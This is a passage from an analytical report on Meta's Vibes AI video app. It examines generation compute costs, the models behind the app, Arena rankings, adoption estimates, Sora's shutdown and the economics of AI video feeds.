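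| After compression by eight | 32 | 96 | 96 |
| After grouping into blocks | 32 | 48 | 48 |

Multiplying the last row gives 73,728 tokens, or about 73,000 as the team puts it.

The transformer uses an operation called attention to compare each of these tokens with every other token. This helps the model keep the tortoise's cap the same colour throughout the video. Attention requires about 5.4 billion comparisons in each of the model's 48 layers, and the software runs all the layers again at every step from noise to video.

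If Ana wanted a clip twice as long at the same frame rate, the model would have to process 147,456 tokens. It would compare each token with twice as many others, so the number of comparisons would quadruple to about 21.7 billion. The total computing would rise by less, because other parts of the model handle each token separately and would do only twice the work. A rough count based on the layer sizes in the paper suggests that each step would take a little over three times as much computing.

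Developers have made longer clips anyway. By November 2026, clips of 15 to 30 seconds were standard among leading models, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

### Why the picture comes first

The same arithmetic helps explain why Vibes has people choose a still image before they animate it. Movie Gen treats an image as a one-frame video of 2,304 tokens, which is 1/32 of the tokens in the full clip and needs about 1/1,000 of the attention comparisons. By the same rough count, a still would need around 1/80 of the computing, so Ana could look at four stills using about 1/20 of the computing that one video takes.

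Those proportions are for Movie Gen, and Vibes may well use separate models for its images and videos. But the gap is so wide that stills almost certainly take much less computing than videos in Vibes too. If three of Ana's four pictures have an ugly lighthouse, she has wasted very little computing.

The chosen picture also gives the video model much more information than a sentence does. It shows the tortoise's appearance, the wall's position and the lighting, so the model mainly has to generate what happens next. Movie Gen's enlarging model has a similar advantage because it starts from a complete low-resolution video, and the team got good results from it in as few as 20 steps.

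A still image can't show whether the movement will look right, so the expensive step, animating it, can still go wrong, as TechRadar's reviewer found with the seagull.

### Midjourney and Black Forest Labs

Meta worked with Midjourney and Black Forest Labs on the early version of Vibes while it continued to develop its own models. Midjourney is an American company known for its image generator, and film studios were already suing it over copyright. Black Forest Labs is the German company behind the Flux image models.

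It's less clear which company did what. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that outside vendors including both companies had handled image generation in Meta AI until July 2026. Cliprise, a vendor's site, named only Black Forest Labs as the source of Vibes' models when it covered Muse Spark, the language model Meta released in April 2026. Cliprise also mentioned a CNBC report, so the two accounts may not be independent.

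Midjourney may have stopped supplying Vibes by April, or Cliprise may have left it out. Black Forest Labs' Flux is best known for still images, so a statement that Vibes ran on the company's models might describe only how the images were made, before they were animated. Midjourney had released a model for animating images a few months before Vibes launched and could have handled that second step, but that's a guess.

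Meta's own research may also have played a part. Before Vibes replaced the Discover feed, Meta released a tool for restyling uploaded videos, with more than 50 preset prompts for changing things like costumes, locations and lighting. The tool drew on Movie Gen research and worked on the first ten seconds of a clip, according to Particle News. The current editor for the Meta AI and Vibes apps also has a ten-second limit, according to Meta's help pages.

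The newer editor could be based on the older one, but their shared time limit is weak evidence of this, since many services limit clip length to save computing power. An editor can also draw on the Movie Gen research without using the 2024 model itself.

### Muse Image and the stills

Meta began to replace its outside suppliers on 7 July 2026, when it released Muse Image. The model came from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI group under Alexandr Wang. Quartz reported that Meta intended to bring image generation in-house.

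In *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), Meta listed the Meta AI app and meta.ai among the places where Muse Image was available. People make vibes in both, so Muse Image probably produces many of the stills they now choose from. The list didn't mention Vibes or its separate app.

When Muse Image makes a picture from a prompt, it can search the web for visual references, write code to draw an accurate chart or QR code, and check its own drafts. If Ana asked for a tortoise in the uniform of a real postal service, the model could look up the uniform first. If the badge came out wrong, it could correct the badge or start the picture again.

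Meta says it didn't design this self-correction. It appeared during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards better results, because corrected pictures received higher rewards. Meta also compared two ways to use extra computing on an image. Generating several pictures and keeping the best one helped at first but soon stopped improving the results. Using the same amount of computing for reasoning worked considerably better.

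The stills take somewhat more computation than the Movie Gen figures suggest, because one picture may involve a search and several drafts. The extra work is probably still worthwhile for Vibes, since a mistake in the still would otherwise carry over into the video.

Muse Image can also combine several reference images, such as a person, an outfit and a place. That would suit the Vibes feature that adds a registered likeness to a scene, although Meta hasn't confirmed that the feature uses this model.

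Meta puts an invisible watermark called Content Seal on images that people make with Muse Image in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai. In July, Meta planned to extend Content Seal to video but had not yet done so, so any watermark on a Vibes video from that time probably came from another Meta system.

### What Meta previewed in Muse Video

Meta showed Muse Video on the same day but didn't release it. The two models share a "pretraining base", meaning they started from the same initial training. Meta described Muse Video as competitive at following prompts, producing realistic pictures and keeping a scene consistent over time.

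Muse Video also has native audio, which generally means the model generates the sound together with the picture. Movie Gen needed a separate model for sound, and Vibes users add music, speech or lip sync with separate tools. With native audio, Ana could ask for a letter to drop into a postbox and get the clank in the same clip. In November, gen-ai.news called native audio a baseline expectation for video models.

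Meta said the preview was weak at matching sound to the picture and at making fast motion physically accurate. Both weaknesses could matter on Vibes, because viewers easily notice when speech and lips don't match, and many short videos depend on someone falling, jumping or dancing.

AI video models in general had struggled with dancing. For The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (January 2026), reporters requested specific dances from leading AI platforms, and none of the resulting videos showed the right one. That test predates Muse Video, and models have improved since. Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now* (5 November 2026) covered a new Meta feature that makes videos of a user's avatar dancing. However, a convincing dance is easier to generate than a correct one, because most viewers will accept any steps that look plausible.

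### How votes produce a rank

Meta also reported that Muse Video ranked third for text-to-video on Arena as of 5 July 2026. Arena is a website where people compare AI models without knowing which is which. For video, voters see two clips that different models made from the same prompt and pick the better one. Arena scores each model from many thousands of these votes.

The scores follow the Elo system, which chess players also use. Only the gap between two scores matters. If model A has score A and model B has score B, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is:

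1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A model is expected to win 50% of its contests against a rival with an equal score, and 64% if it leads by 100 points. If A leads B by 100 points but wins 80 of their next 100 contests, the gap was too small, and A's score should rise relative to B's. A model can also gain points on a rival it has never faced, because the two have met some of the same opponents.

Small gaps in score mean very little. Voters should prefer a model with a 23-point lead about 53% of the time, according to *AI Video Benchmarks Explained*, a guide from an AI video vendor. Scores also have a margin of error, which shrinks as votes come in. Arena (2026) published a leaderboard on 6 March with 37 models and almost 247,000 votes. The top five models were within 15 points of each other, and the leader's true rank could have been anywhere from first to sixth.

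By 12 May, a ByteDance model had a clear lead on Arena with 1457 points, ahead of an Alibaba model with 1435. A Google model was third with 1372, though its rank could plausibly have been anywhere from third to eighth. So "No. 3" can describe a model that is clearly behind two leaders and roughly level with several others. Meta's claim was impressive for a first attempt, but the rank alone doesn't show whether Muse Video was closer to the leaders or to the models below it.

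In July, the two models ranked ahead of Meta's video model were Google's Gemini Omni Flash and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, according to *余家辉交卷！Meta MSL连发图像/视频模型* (2026) from the Chinese AI news outlet 量子位. In early September, Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered the top three as soon as it joined the leaderboard, according to IT之家's weekly summary, *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

By the week of 9 to 15 November, Seedance 2.0 had fallen to sixth, with Seedance 2.5 seventh and Wan 3.0 eighth, according to IT之家. If Muse Video was still behind Seedance 2.0, it could have been ninth at best. But its score may have changed by then, and IT之家 treats models whose scores fall within the margin of error as tied.

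The ranking is also an imperfect guide to how well Muse Video would do on Vibes. Arena's text-to-video voters judge clips made from a written prompt, while most vibes begin with a picture the user has already approved. A model could be excellent at inventing a scene but mediocre at animating an existing picture. Voters also don't have to wait several minutes for a clip on a phone or remix it afterwards.

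### Does Vibes use Muse Video?

Nothing public shows that Vibes uses Muse Video. In July, Meta said the model was "coming soon to creators and in Meta AI", and it doesn't seem to have announced a launch by early December. The July announcement still had the same wording in late October, but this is weaker evidence that the model hadn't launched, because companies often leave old announcements unchanged.

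*Meta AI Vibes*, a guide from Magic Hour, another AI video company, reports that Meta's Vibes page and launch announcement had no complete list of models as of 13 September 2026. Meta may have tested Muse Video with some users or switched to it without an announcement.

It's hard to tell from the name "Muse" which model a feature uses, because Meta gives that name to several products. Since 8 September, it has also been the name of a personal AI agent (software that carries out tasks for its user), according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The dancing avatars that arrived in November are called Muse avatars, but the name doesn't establish that Muse Video animates them.

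Most likely, Muse Image makes the stills, at least in the Meta AI app, and either an outside model or an unannounced Meta model animates them. Meta could replace any of these models without changing the app's interface.

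## Has the Vibes app caught on?

The standalone Vibes app probably hasn't caught on, judging by the few public estimates. It had roughly 136,000 monthly users on Android phones in August 2026, about six months after Meta began testing it. The Meta AI app, which also contains the Vibes feed, is much more popular, but people also use it to chat with the assistant or manage their glasses, and Meta hasn't disclosed how many watch the videos.

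Meta blurred this difference in February by treating steady growth in Meta AI use as a sign of demand for a separate app, according to TechCrunch's *Meta tests a standalone app for its AI-generated 'Vibes' videos*.

### A jump in Meta AI's daily users

The Meta AI app grew quickly just after Vibes launched on 25 September 2025. Similarweb, which estimates how many people use websites and apps, put the Meta AI app's daily users at about 775,000 in mid-September and 2.7 million on 17 October. *Meta AI app surges past 2.7 million daily users* (Çelebi, 2025) reported these figures and noted that the rise coincided with the launch.

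Daily installs rose too, from under 200,000 to about 300,000. Meta didn't release the app in its current form until April 2025, so its 4,000 downloads a day in late 2024 aren't a very useful comparison, though Tom's Guide's *Meta AI’s mobile app just crossed 2 million daily users* cites them as a reason to find the turnaround especially impressive.

Daily users grew much faster than installs. If "under 200,000" means just under, installs rose by about half. If new users had kept returning at the old rate, daily users would eventually have risen by about half too, to around 1.2 million. They actually more than tripled, so people were probably coming back more often. A feed with new videos every day would have that effect, but so would frequent notifications.

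Similarweb's figures for 17 October show Meta AI's daily users up 15.6%, while ChatGPT, Grok and Perplexity each lost between 2% and 8% of theirs. A general surge of interest in AI apps is therefore an unlikely explanation for Meta AI's growth. But Çelebi doesn't specify the period over which Similarweb measured these changes, and if it was a single day, they could be mostly random variation.

### Vibes, Sora or Meta's own promotion?

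Meta could have produced much of the growth by promoting the app. Similarweb found no meaningful connection between the growth and search or advertising, but it warned that its model might miss promotions inside Facebook and Instagram. This is a large gap, because Meta can show a link to one of its apps to an enormous audience without buying ads.

The effect of the videos is also hard to separate from the effect of promotion, because vibes cross-posted to Instagram advertise the app. Someone who installed the app after seeing one did so both because of the video and because Instagram had shown it to them.

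OpenAI's Sora app may also have helped. Çelebi suggests that the publicity around Sora could have led people to try Meta AI for comparison, or that people without an invitation to Sora could have settled for Vibes. In the second case, Meta's growth would have depended partly on how long OpenAI kept Sora invite-only.

Daily figures would help to test this, but the published ones cover only the start and end of the four weeks. Sora came out five days after Vibes, so it can't explain any growth in those five days. A breakdown by country would also help, because Meta didn't bring the feed to Europe until November. A similar jump among Europeans in October would suggest that something other than Vibes was responsible.

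Vibes was probably a major cause of the growth, given the timing and the apparent rise in return visits. It is unclear how much of the growth would have happened without Sora or Instagram.

### What Meta reported for the end of 2025

Meta's next figure, from its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* on 28 January 2026, was less informative. Chief financial officer Susan Li said the number of "daily actives generating media" within Meta AI had tripled year over year, according to MarketBeat.

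This seems to be the claim that Social Media Today described as a tripling of content in the Meta AI app. Li was counting the people who made media on a given day, not the amount they made. PPC Land wrote that they did so "through Meta AI", which could include the assistant inside WhatsApp and Meta's other apps. If so, a comparison with the end of 2024 makes sense, even though the separate Meta AI app didn't exist yet.

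The figure might also count someone who asked the assistant in WhatsApp for a picture of a birthday cake, which makes it less relevant to Vibes. Like Meta's earlier claims, this one has no starting number and leaves out people who only watch. As reported, it doesn't mention Vibes or separate videos from still images.

The Meta AI app remained popular in 2026, but by then people had reasons besides Vibes to use it. By April, the app had passed 50 million downloads on Google Play, where it was listed as "Meta AI - Vibes & AI Glasses" (*Meta AI*). On 8 April, Meta released its Muse Spark language model, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). In May, Tech Dev Notes reported that the app ranked ninth in the US App Store and was on the charts in 113 countries.

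The better assistant could easily explain that ranking. In the app's App Store description in May, Meta still invited people to create and share vibes, but it also called the app the "required companion" for its glasses, so buyers had to install it whether or not they liked AI videos. By June, AppStance listed the app as just "Meta AI". Meta had presumably decided that the feed was no longer a main selling point.

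### Android estimates for the Vibes app

The only public estimates of the separate app's installs and users come from AppGoblin and cover only Android. A page saved on 25 February 2026 gives AppGoblin's estimate of total installs as 282,800. By 12 August, AppGoblin had raised that estimate to about 1.4 million and estimated 136,000 monthly users.

So monthly users amounted to about 10% of all installs:

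136,000 / 1,400,000 ≈ 9.7%

Even this may overstate the app's popularity, because monthly users include people who have only just installed it. AppGoblin estimated 81,000 installs over the previous four weeks. If all those people opened the app at least once, they made up more than half of the monthly users. The remaining 55,000 or so would be about 4% of the roughly 1.3 million earlier installs. Apps generally lose most of the people who try them, but this would still be a small base for a social network.

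New installs had also slowed. The app gained about 1.12 million installs in the 24 weeks between the two pages, or around 46,000 a week. It averaged about 20,000 a week over the last four of those weeks, with 18,000 in the latest. AppGoblin called this steady growth, which is fair for those four weeks, but the app must have grown much faster earlier in the year.

The exact dates of the estimates are uncertain because a stored page can display older data. The average would be about 42,000 installs a week if the February estimate dated from 5 February, when news of the test broke, and about 51,000 if the August estimate was two weeks old. In either case, installs had fallen to half their average rate or less.

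A bigger problem is that AppGoblin's figures could be wrong. Google Play shows a rough download total for each app, such as "5M+", so outsiders can check an install estimate against it. Google shows nothing similar for monthly users. The estimate of 136,000 monthly users, along with the percentages based on it, is therefore less reliable than the estimate of 1.4 million installs.

Still, the estimate would have to be far too low for the app to be a hit. Brazil and Mexico, the first two test countries, have more than 300 million people between them. Even if all the app's Android users lived there, fewer than one person in 2,000 would be using it in a given month.

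Meta's other AI apps have done much better. According to Similarweb, 2.7 million people opened the Meta AI app in a single day, about 20 times as many as AppGoblin estimates used the Vibes app in a month. Similarweb's figure includes iPhones and many more countries, which accounts for some of the gap. Meta's personal agent, Muse, launched in September 2026 and had over five million Android downloads by late October, according to Google Play's *Muse from Meta*. The Vibes app took about six months to reach 1.4 million. Muse may have been available more widely, and people can also find more uses for an agent than for a feed of AI videos.

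### Low ratings on iPhones

Comparable install estimates don't exist for iPhones because Apple doesn't publish download totals. Android phones are much more common than iPhones in Brazil and Mexico, so including iPhones probably wouldn't increase the number of users several-fold.

Vibes has poor star ratings on Apple's App Store. In mid-August, it had 2.6 stars in Brazil, the lowest of Meta's 12 listed apps there, according to unstar.app's *Meta Platforms, Inc*. Later that month, unstar.app showed it with 3.7 stars in the Philippines, again the lowest of Meta's apps.

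But unstar.app doesn't give the number of ratings behind either score, and a few annoyed users can lower a new app's average. The Android score is even less useful because AppGoblin showed 4.09 stars next to a count of zero ratings.

### Where people can get the app

Meta hasn't published a list of countries for the Vibes app. The known locations come from news reports and app store listings:

| Date in 2026 | Country | Evidence |
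| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Brazil and Mexico | Social Media Today's report of the first test |
| May | Mexico | iPhone listing found by Marlvel.ai |
| Mid-August | Brazil | iPhone listing with a rating on unstar.app |
| Late August | Philippines | iPhone listing with a rating on unstar.app |

The app has therefore reached at least three countries, including the Philippines. The date shows only that the listing existed by then, so Meta may have opened the app there months earlier. Some features may also be unavailable there, since AppGoblin's copy of the store description limits some Vibes features to "select countries and languages".

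None of this evidence shows that the separate app was available in the United States or Europe. In November 2025, Meta launched only the Vibes feed in the Meta AI app in Europe. Meta may have released the separate app in other countries without press coverage.

The latest sign that the app was still running is from about 22 November 2026, nine months after the test began, when Meta updated its instructions for adding people to videos. They included separate steps for the Vibes app and a warning that the Meta AI and Vibes apps were "not yet available everywhere". The word "yet" suggests that Meta still hoped to expand, but the warning covers both apps and could just be standard wording.

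### Meta's year of experimental apps

A quiet, limited release was normal for Meta in 2026. In May, the company put Forum, a Reddit-like app for Facebook Groups, in Apple's App Store without an announcement. A spokesperson said Meta tests "lots of new products publicly" to see what people find interesting and useful (Kuo, 2026, *Meta Platforms Quietly Releases New App for Facebook Groups*).

Meta had also recently launched Instants, an app for disappearing photos. Like Vibes, it is both a separate app and a feature of a larger one, in this case Instagram. This arrangement lets Meta try a separate app without taking the feature away from people who already use it, and keep the feature if the app fails.

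The number of experiments was partly deliberate. *Scale Without Sluggishness*, by mbideepdives, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Zuckerberg discussed whether Meta could build 50 new apps but thought it should start with a few. By August, Creative Bloq's *Meta's new social media app swaps photos and reels* had listed Vibes as part of a "wave of experimental projects".

Meta was also making these apps faster by using its own AI models to generate code, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids*. One of the two new apps was Waddle World, a virtual-pet game that was available only in the Philippines in October.

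When Meta is ready to promote a product, it announces it formally. On 17 November, it announced a messaging app from Instagram in a newsroom post, *Introducing Direct* (2026). It had also announced the Vibes feed on its newsroom site, but it told the public about the separate Vibes app only through statements to reporters.

### Pocket went from Brazil to the US in two months

Pocket, the most useful comparison for Vibes, is much like it but with games instead of videos. People type a prompt to get a "gizmo", a small interactive game or toy, which they can publish to a scrolling feed for others to play or remix.

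Pocket appeared in the app stores on 29 June 2026, according to data from the research firm Appfigures cited in APH Networks' *Meta quietly launches vibe-coded gaming app Pocket*. On 2 July, it was listed but seemingly unavailable in the US, according to Washenko's (2026) *Meta has released an app for making generative AI games*. Meta was testing it in Brazil.

Bonk (2026) reports in *Meta's app for creating generative AI minigames is now available* that Americans could use Pocket by 20 August. That was less than eight weeks after its first listing. By late November, the Vibes app had been in testing for more than nine months without any confirmed US release.

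Pocket had a head start, which may be why its test appears to have gone well when the Vibes test didn't. Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US* that Pocket came from the team behind Gizmo, an existing app that Business Insider found almost identical. Meta hired that team in March and licensed the technology. By the time Pocket reached Brazil, its developers had already learned a lot from Gizmo's users.

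Americans also had less need for a separate Vibes app, since they could already watch and make vibes in the Meta AI app. A wider release of Pocket gave them something Meta didn't offer elsewhere. Generating video also takes a lot of computing power, so Meta may have been more cautious about offering it to millions more people.

Pocket's quick expansion doesn't prove that Vibes failed its test, but it does rule out the excuse that Meta always needs a year to take an experimental app from Brazil to the United States.

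### What a test in a few countries can show

The limited test in Brazil lets Meta measure how many people install the app, return after a month, and make videos rather than just watch them. It also lets Meta find faults before they affect a larger audience. People outside the company can see almost none of these results.

Testing in a few countries also suits an app that people use with friends. If Meta had offered Vibes to 100,000 people scattered around the world, Ana would probably have had no friends on it to put in her tortoise videos. With a release across her country, her friends can install it too. Early users also don't open an empty feed, because the app shares its posts with the Meta AI app.

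But that overlap makes success harder to measure. Suppose Ana watches vibes in the Meta AI app for twenty minutes a day, then installs the Vibes app and watches there for twenty minutes instead. The new app gains an install and a daily user, but Meta gains no viewing time. To find out whether the separate app adds anything, Meta would have to measure the total time people spend on vibes in both apps, then compare Brazil with a similar country that has only the Meta AI app. AppGoblin's estimates can't distinguish new viewers from people like Ana.

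Meta also couldn't assume that Americans would behave like Brazilians. Americans may have different tastes in videos and different alternatives to the app, and advertisers generally pay much more to reach them. Good or bad results in Brazil therefore might not predict whether the app would make money in the US.

Many people will try a new AI video tool, and some will use it heavily for a week, so a long test measures lasting use better than a short one. Most of the novelty should have worn off after nine months of testing in Brazil and Mexico, so Meta probably has a good idea of how many people keep using Vibes. It hasn't published that number, and it has never said how many would be enough.

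## Why did Sora close, and could Vibes pay for itself?

OpenAI closed Sora mainly to free computing power for products it expected would earn more. Sora's reported losses of about $1 million a day can only have made the decision easier. Vibes has the same basic cost problem, because Meta has to pay for computing whenever someone makes a video. An app like this could still cover its costs if people watched hundreds of videos for each one they made, but Sora's users seem to have made a lot of videos.

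### Sora's seven months

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 30 September 2025 | OpenAI launches the Sora app on iPhones, by invitation only |
| Early October 2025 | Sora passes 1 million downloads within five days |
| November 2025 | Downloads peak at about 3.3 million for the month |
| December 2025 | OpenAI and Disney announce a partnership |
| February 2026 | Downloads fall to about 1.1 million for the month |
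| 24 March 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will close Sora |
| 26 April 2026 | The app and website close |
| 24 September 2026 | The API closes |

The download figures are estimates from Appfigures. Downloads peaked in November because Sora reached Android phones that month, even though iPhone downloads fell. Broderick and Bumas, in *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*, give 1.9 million November downloads on iPhones and 1.4 million on Android. iPhone downloads had been nearly 2.7 million in October.

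Estimates of Sora's December downloads conflict. Broderick and Bumas count about 3.2 million on iPhone and Android combined, almost as many as in November. But ContentGrip's *OpenAI's Sora app hits a wall after early success* (2026) reports a 32% drop from November, which would leave about 2.3 million. Both cite Appfigures, so the firm may have revised its estimates. By January, downloads had fallen to 1.2 million.

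The API, which let other companies' software generate videos with OpenAI's Sora models, stayed open for five months after the app closed. OpenAI's developer guide, *Video generation with Sora*, confirms that the API closed on 24 September as planned. OpenAI recommends a substitute for most of the models it retires, but its *Deprecations* page lists none for the Sora models.

### Why OpenAI wanted the chips back

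OpenAI said it was closing Sora because demand for computing was growing and the company was narrowing its focus. In the same statement, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), the company said the Sora researchers would keep simulating the physical world to help with robotics. Chief executive Sam Altman later said he loved Sora but that "we need to concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies, according to Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*.

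*The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, Wall Street Journal, 2026) gives the most detailed account of Sora's closure. OpenAI was weeks away from finishing a model code-named Spud and needed chips for the coding and business products that would run on it, a market Anthropic was winning. Meanwhile, the Sora team was about to train a new video model for ChatGPT, which OpenAI cancelled after working out the cost.

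Other reported reasons fit with this one. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* reports that OpenAI was preparing to go public and that its head of applications, Fidji Simo, had told staff the week before that the company was pausing "side quests". Closing Sora also removed a source of copyright complaints and deepfakes before investors looked closely at the company.

Commentators disagreed about whether money or chips mattered more in OpenAI's decision to close Sora. Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down* argues that the need for computing power decided it, not the bills. Boing Boing concluded that OpenAI had realised Sora would never be profitable. These explanations overlap, because a chip can't run a coding tool while it is generating a video. Part of the cost of a Sora clip was therefore the money OpenAI could have earned by using the chip for something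 else, which economists call an opportunity cost. OpenAI could have had a good reason to close Sora even if the app had covered its bills.

The end of the API supports the chip explanation, because a company that only wanted to stop the losses from a free app would probably have kept its paying customers. Developers paid for every video they generated through the API, so OpenAI could have raised the price if it was too low. Jin and Toonkel report that OpenAI at first planned to keep selling video generation through ChatGPT, but it dropped that plan too.

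### The end of the Disney deal

In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. It also planned to show selected Sora videos on its streaming service, Disney+. The deal gave Disney evidence that AI companies would pay for its characters. The day before the announcement, Disney had accused Google of infringing its copyrights on a massive scale.

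The two companies were also testing a version of Sora for Disney's staff, who could have used it for marketing campaigns and special effects. Disney expected to introduce it as early as that spring. Many Disney executives learned that OpenAI was closing Sora less than an hour before the public did, according to Jin and Toonkel.

Disney's investment never went through and no money changed hands, according to a source cited in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Disney said publicly that it respected OpenAI's decision. OpenAI was evidently willing to risk losing a billion-dollar investment to get out of video, although Altman said the companies were still looking for a way to work together.

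### Making a video costs more than showing one

TikTok doesn't pay to make most of the clips on its feed, because the people who film them supply the camera, the time and the subject. TikTok stores each clip and sends copies to viewers, which costs very little per view. Newport pointed out in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* that these low costs let TikTok stay free for everyone and even pay its creators.

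Showing a finished AI video costs Meta little, but generating it is expensive, and the cost rises steeply with the length of the clip. If Ana generates five videos of her clay tortoise and posts only the best one, Meta pays for all five. Meta spends the same amount on generation whether nobody watches the posted video or a million people do, but a million views would make the cost per view tiny.

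Sora's designers wanted people to make videos, so they built the feed to inspire people instead of keeping them scrolling. In an interview summarised in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, they said nearly 100% of users created something on their first day and 70% did so when they came back. This aim may be more admirable than TikTok's, but it is much more expensive to pursue.

### Where the estimate of $15 million a day came from

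The best-known figure for Sora's costs comes from Forbes (2025), which estimated in November that OpenAI could be spending about $15 million a day on the videos. OpenAI declined to comment or to share its usage data. Forbes therefore multiplied four estimates:

4.5 million users × 25% × 10 videos a day × $1.30 ≈ $14.6 million a day

The $1.30 came from Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald. Mathivanan assumed that a ten-second clip took about 40 minutes of total chip time, split across four chips, and that renting a chip cost just under $2 an hour. Two-thirds of an hour at that price is about $1.30. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis thought the figure seemed reasonable and provided the assumption that a quarter of users posted an average of ten videos a day.

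Forbes compared the $1.30 with OpenAI's API price, which was $1 for ten seconds of video from the standard model and $3 from the better one. The comparison is a weak check because it works only if OpenAI priced its API close to cost. In the app, users who ran out of free videos could buy ten more for about $4, according to Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*. At about 40 cents each, the extra videos either lost OpenAI money or cost much less than $1.30 to make.

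The number of users is more doubtful. If a quarter of 4.5 million users posted every day, that would be 1.125 million people, but Sora's daily users peaked at about a million, according to Similarweb figures that the Wall Street Journal published later. Forbes seems to have counted almost everyone who had installed the app as a user, and many of them had presumably tried it once and left.

Some of the errors make Forbes's estimate too low. Forbes left out drafts that people never posted and videos that OpenAI blocked after generating them, both of which use computing power. It disclosed these caveats and described the result as an estimate. Sora's head, Bill Peebles, had just called the economics "completely unsustainable", which supports the idea that Sora cost too much to run but doesn't confirm any particular figure.

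### A loss of $1 million a day

Four months later, Jin and Toonkel reported that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Their report is still better evidence than the Forbes estimate, because that person may have known OpenAI's actual costs.

Kotaku described the $1 million as Sora's cost to OpenAI, but that figure was the loss after revenue, so the cost must have been higher. The difference was probably small, given how little people spent in the app.

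The two figures are easier to reconcile than they look. By the months before it closed, Sora had fewer than 500,000 daily users. Putting 500,000 into the Forbes calculation and leaving everything else alone gives:

500,000 users × 25% × 10 videos a day × $1.30 ≈ $1.6 million a day

So the number of users could explain most of the gap, and Mathivanan's cost per video may have been about right. If 70% of those 500,000 people made videos, as the Sora team's figure for returning users suggests, $1 million a day would pay for about two videos each at $1.30, which seems plausible. The app allowed about five free videos a day by the time OpenAI announced the closure, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, from the AI newsletter The Batch.

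This doesn't prove either figure is right. Jin and Toonkel don't say which period the $1 million covers, and OpenAI probably spent more per day in October, when more people were using Sora.

### How little Sora earned

People spent about $2.1 million on in-app purchases over Sora's lifetime, according to Appfigures data in ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months*. Monthly spending peaked at $540,000 in December, or about $17,000 a day, and fell to $367,000 in January.

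Comparing the lifetime total with $15 million a day makes Sora look absurd, and many articles put the two numbers close together. The comparison depends heavily on which estimate of costs is right:

| If Sora cost | $2.1 million would pay for |
| --- | --- |
| $15 million a day | Less than three and a half hours |
| $1 million a day | About two days |
| $100,000 a day | Three weeks |

The bottom row is a hypothetical case in which the reported loss is ten times too high. Even then, in-app purchases would have covered only a small part of the cost. They averaged about $12,000 a day up to the day OpenAI announced the closure.

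Sora also had income besides in-app purchases. The Batch reports that most of the revenue came from ChatGPT subscribers, who paid $20 or $200 a month for plans that included Sora. It's hard to know how much of that money to credit to Sora, since many people would have subscribed anyway. Earning $1 million a day from the $20 plan would take 1.5 million people who subscribed only for the videos. That is more than Sora's highest daily number of users, so subscriptions are unlikely to have covered the shortfall.

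### A break-even formula

A video app covers its costs if, over a month:

revenue per user > videos made per user × cost per video + other costs per user

"Videos made" includes the drafts that nobody posts. "Other costs" covers storage, moderation, staff and showing the videos.

Ad revenue would depend on how much people watch. Suppose the app shows one ad for every five clips and advertisers pay $5 per 1,000 ads, so it earns $1 per 1,000 clips watched. Suppose also that other costs are 20 cents per user per month. These are round numbers for illustration, and neither Meta nor OpenAI has published the real ones.

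| Type of user | Clips watched | Videos made | Cost per video | Ad revenue | Total cost | Profit or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keen maker | 900 | 60 | $1.30 | $0.90 | $78.20 | −$77.30 |
| Keen maker, cheap videos | 900 | 60 | $0.10 | $0.90 | $6.20 | −$5.30 |
| Mostly watches | 3,000 | 3 | $1.30 | $3.00 | $4.10 | −$1.10 |
| Mostly watches, cheap videos | 3,000 | 3 | $0.10 | $3.00 | $0.50 | +$2.50 |

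Users who make two videos a day and watch 30 lose the company money even when a video costs only ten cents to make, because the ads they see don't bring in nearly enough revenue. Users who mostly watch are profitable if videos are cheap to make, and close to break-even if they aren't.

Leaving out the other costs, the formula also gives the audience that each video needs:

views needed per video = cost per video ÷ ad revenue per view

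At a tenth of a cent per view, a $1.30 video needs 1,300 views to break even, and a ten-cent video needs 100. The average across all videos people make, including drafts, has to reach that level, and it can't exceed the number of clips watched divided by the number made. For the keen makers in the table, that is 900 ÷ 60, or 15 views per video. A hit with millions of views doesn't raise the average if people watch it in place of other clips on the same feed.

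Profit also depends on the advertising rate. If the app earned only 20 cents per 1,000 clips, as it might in a country where ads are cheap, the most profitable user in the table would bring in 60 cents and cost 50.

### What advertising could bring in for Vibes

Meta knows how to make money from a short-video feed, because it already sells ads on Reels. It doesn't appear to have announced ads in the Vibes feed, so the app may have no direct advertising income. Meta could test the app without ads and add them later if enough people keep using it.

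Vibes can also help Meta earn money on its other apps, because what people do with Meta's AI features can affect the ads they see there. If Ana's videos lead Instagram to show her an ad for a tortoise heat lamp and she buys one, Vibes may be partly responsible for the sale.

Meta earned almost $200 billion from advertising in 2025, according to its annual results. If better ads raised that revenue by 0.2%, Meta would gain about $400 million, slightly more than a year of losses at $1 million a day.

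But Vibes probably couldn't produce even that. Meta gets the same kind of information from people who chat with its assistant, and text takes far less computing than video. Chats are probably more useful to advertisers too. Someone who asks which tent to buy is probably about to buy one, while someone who asks for a video of a tortoise may not want to buy anything.

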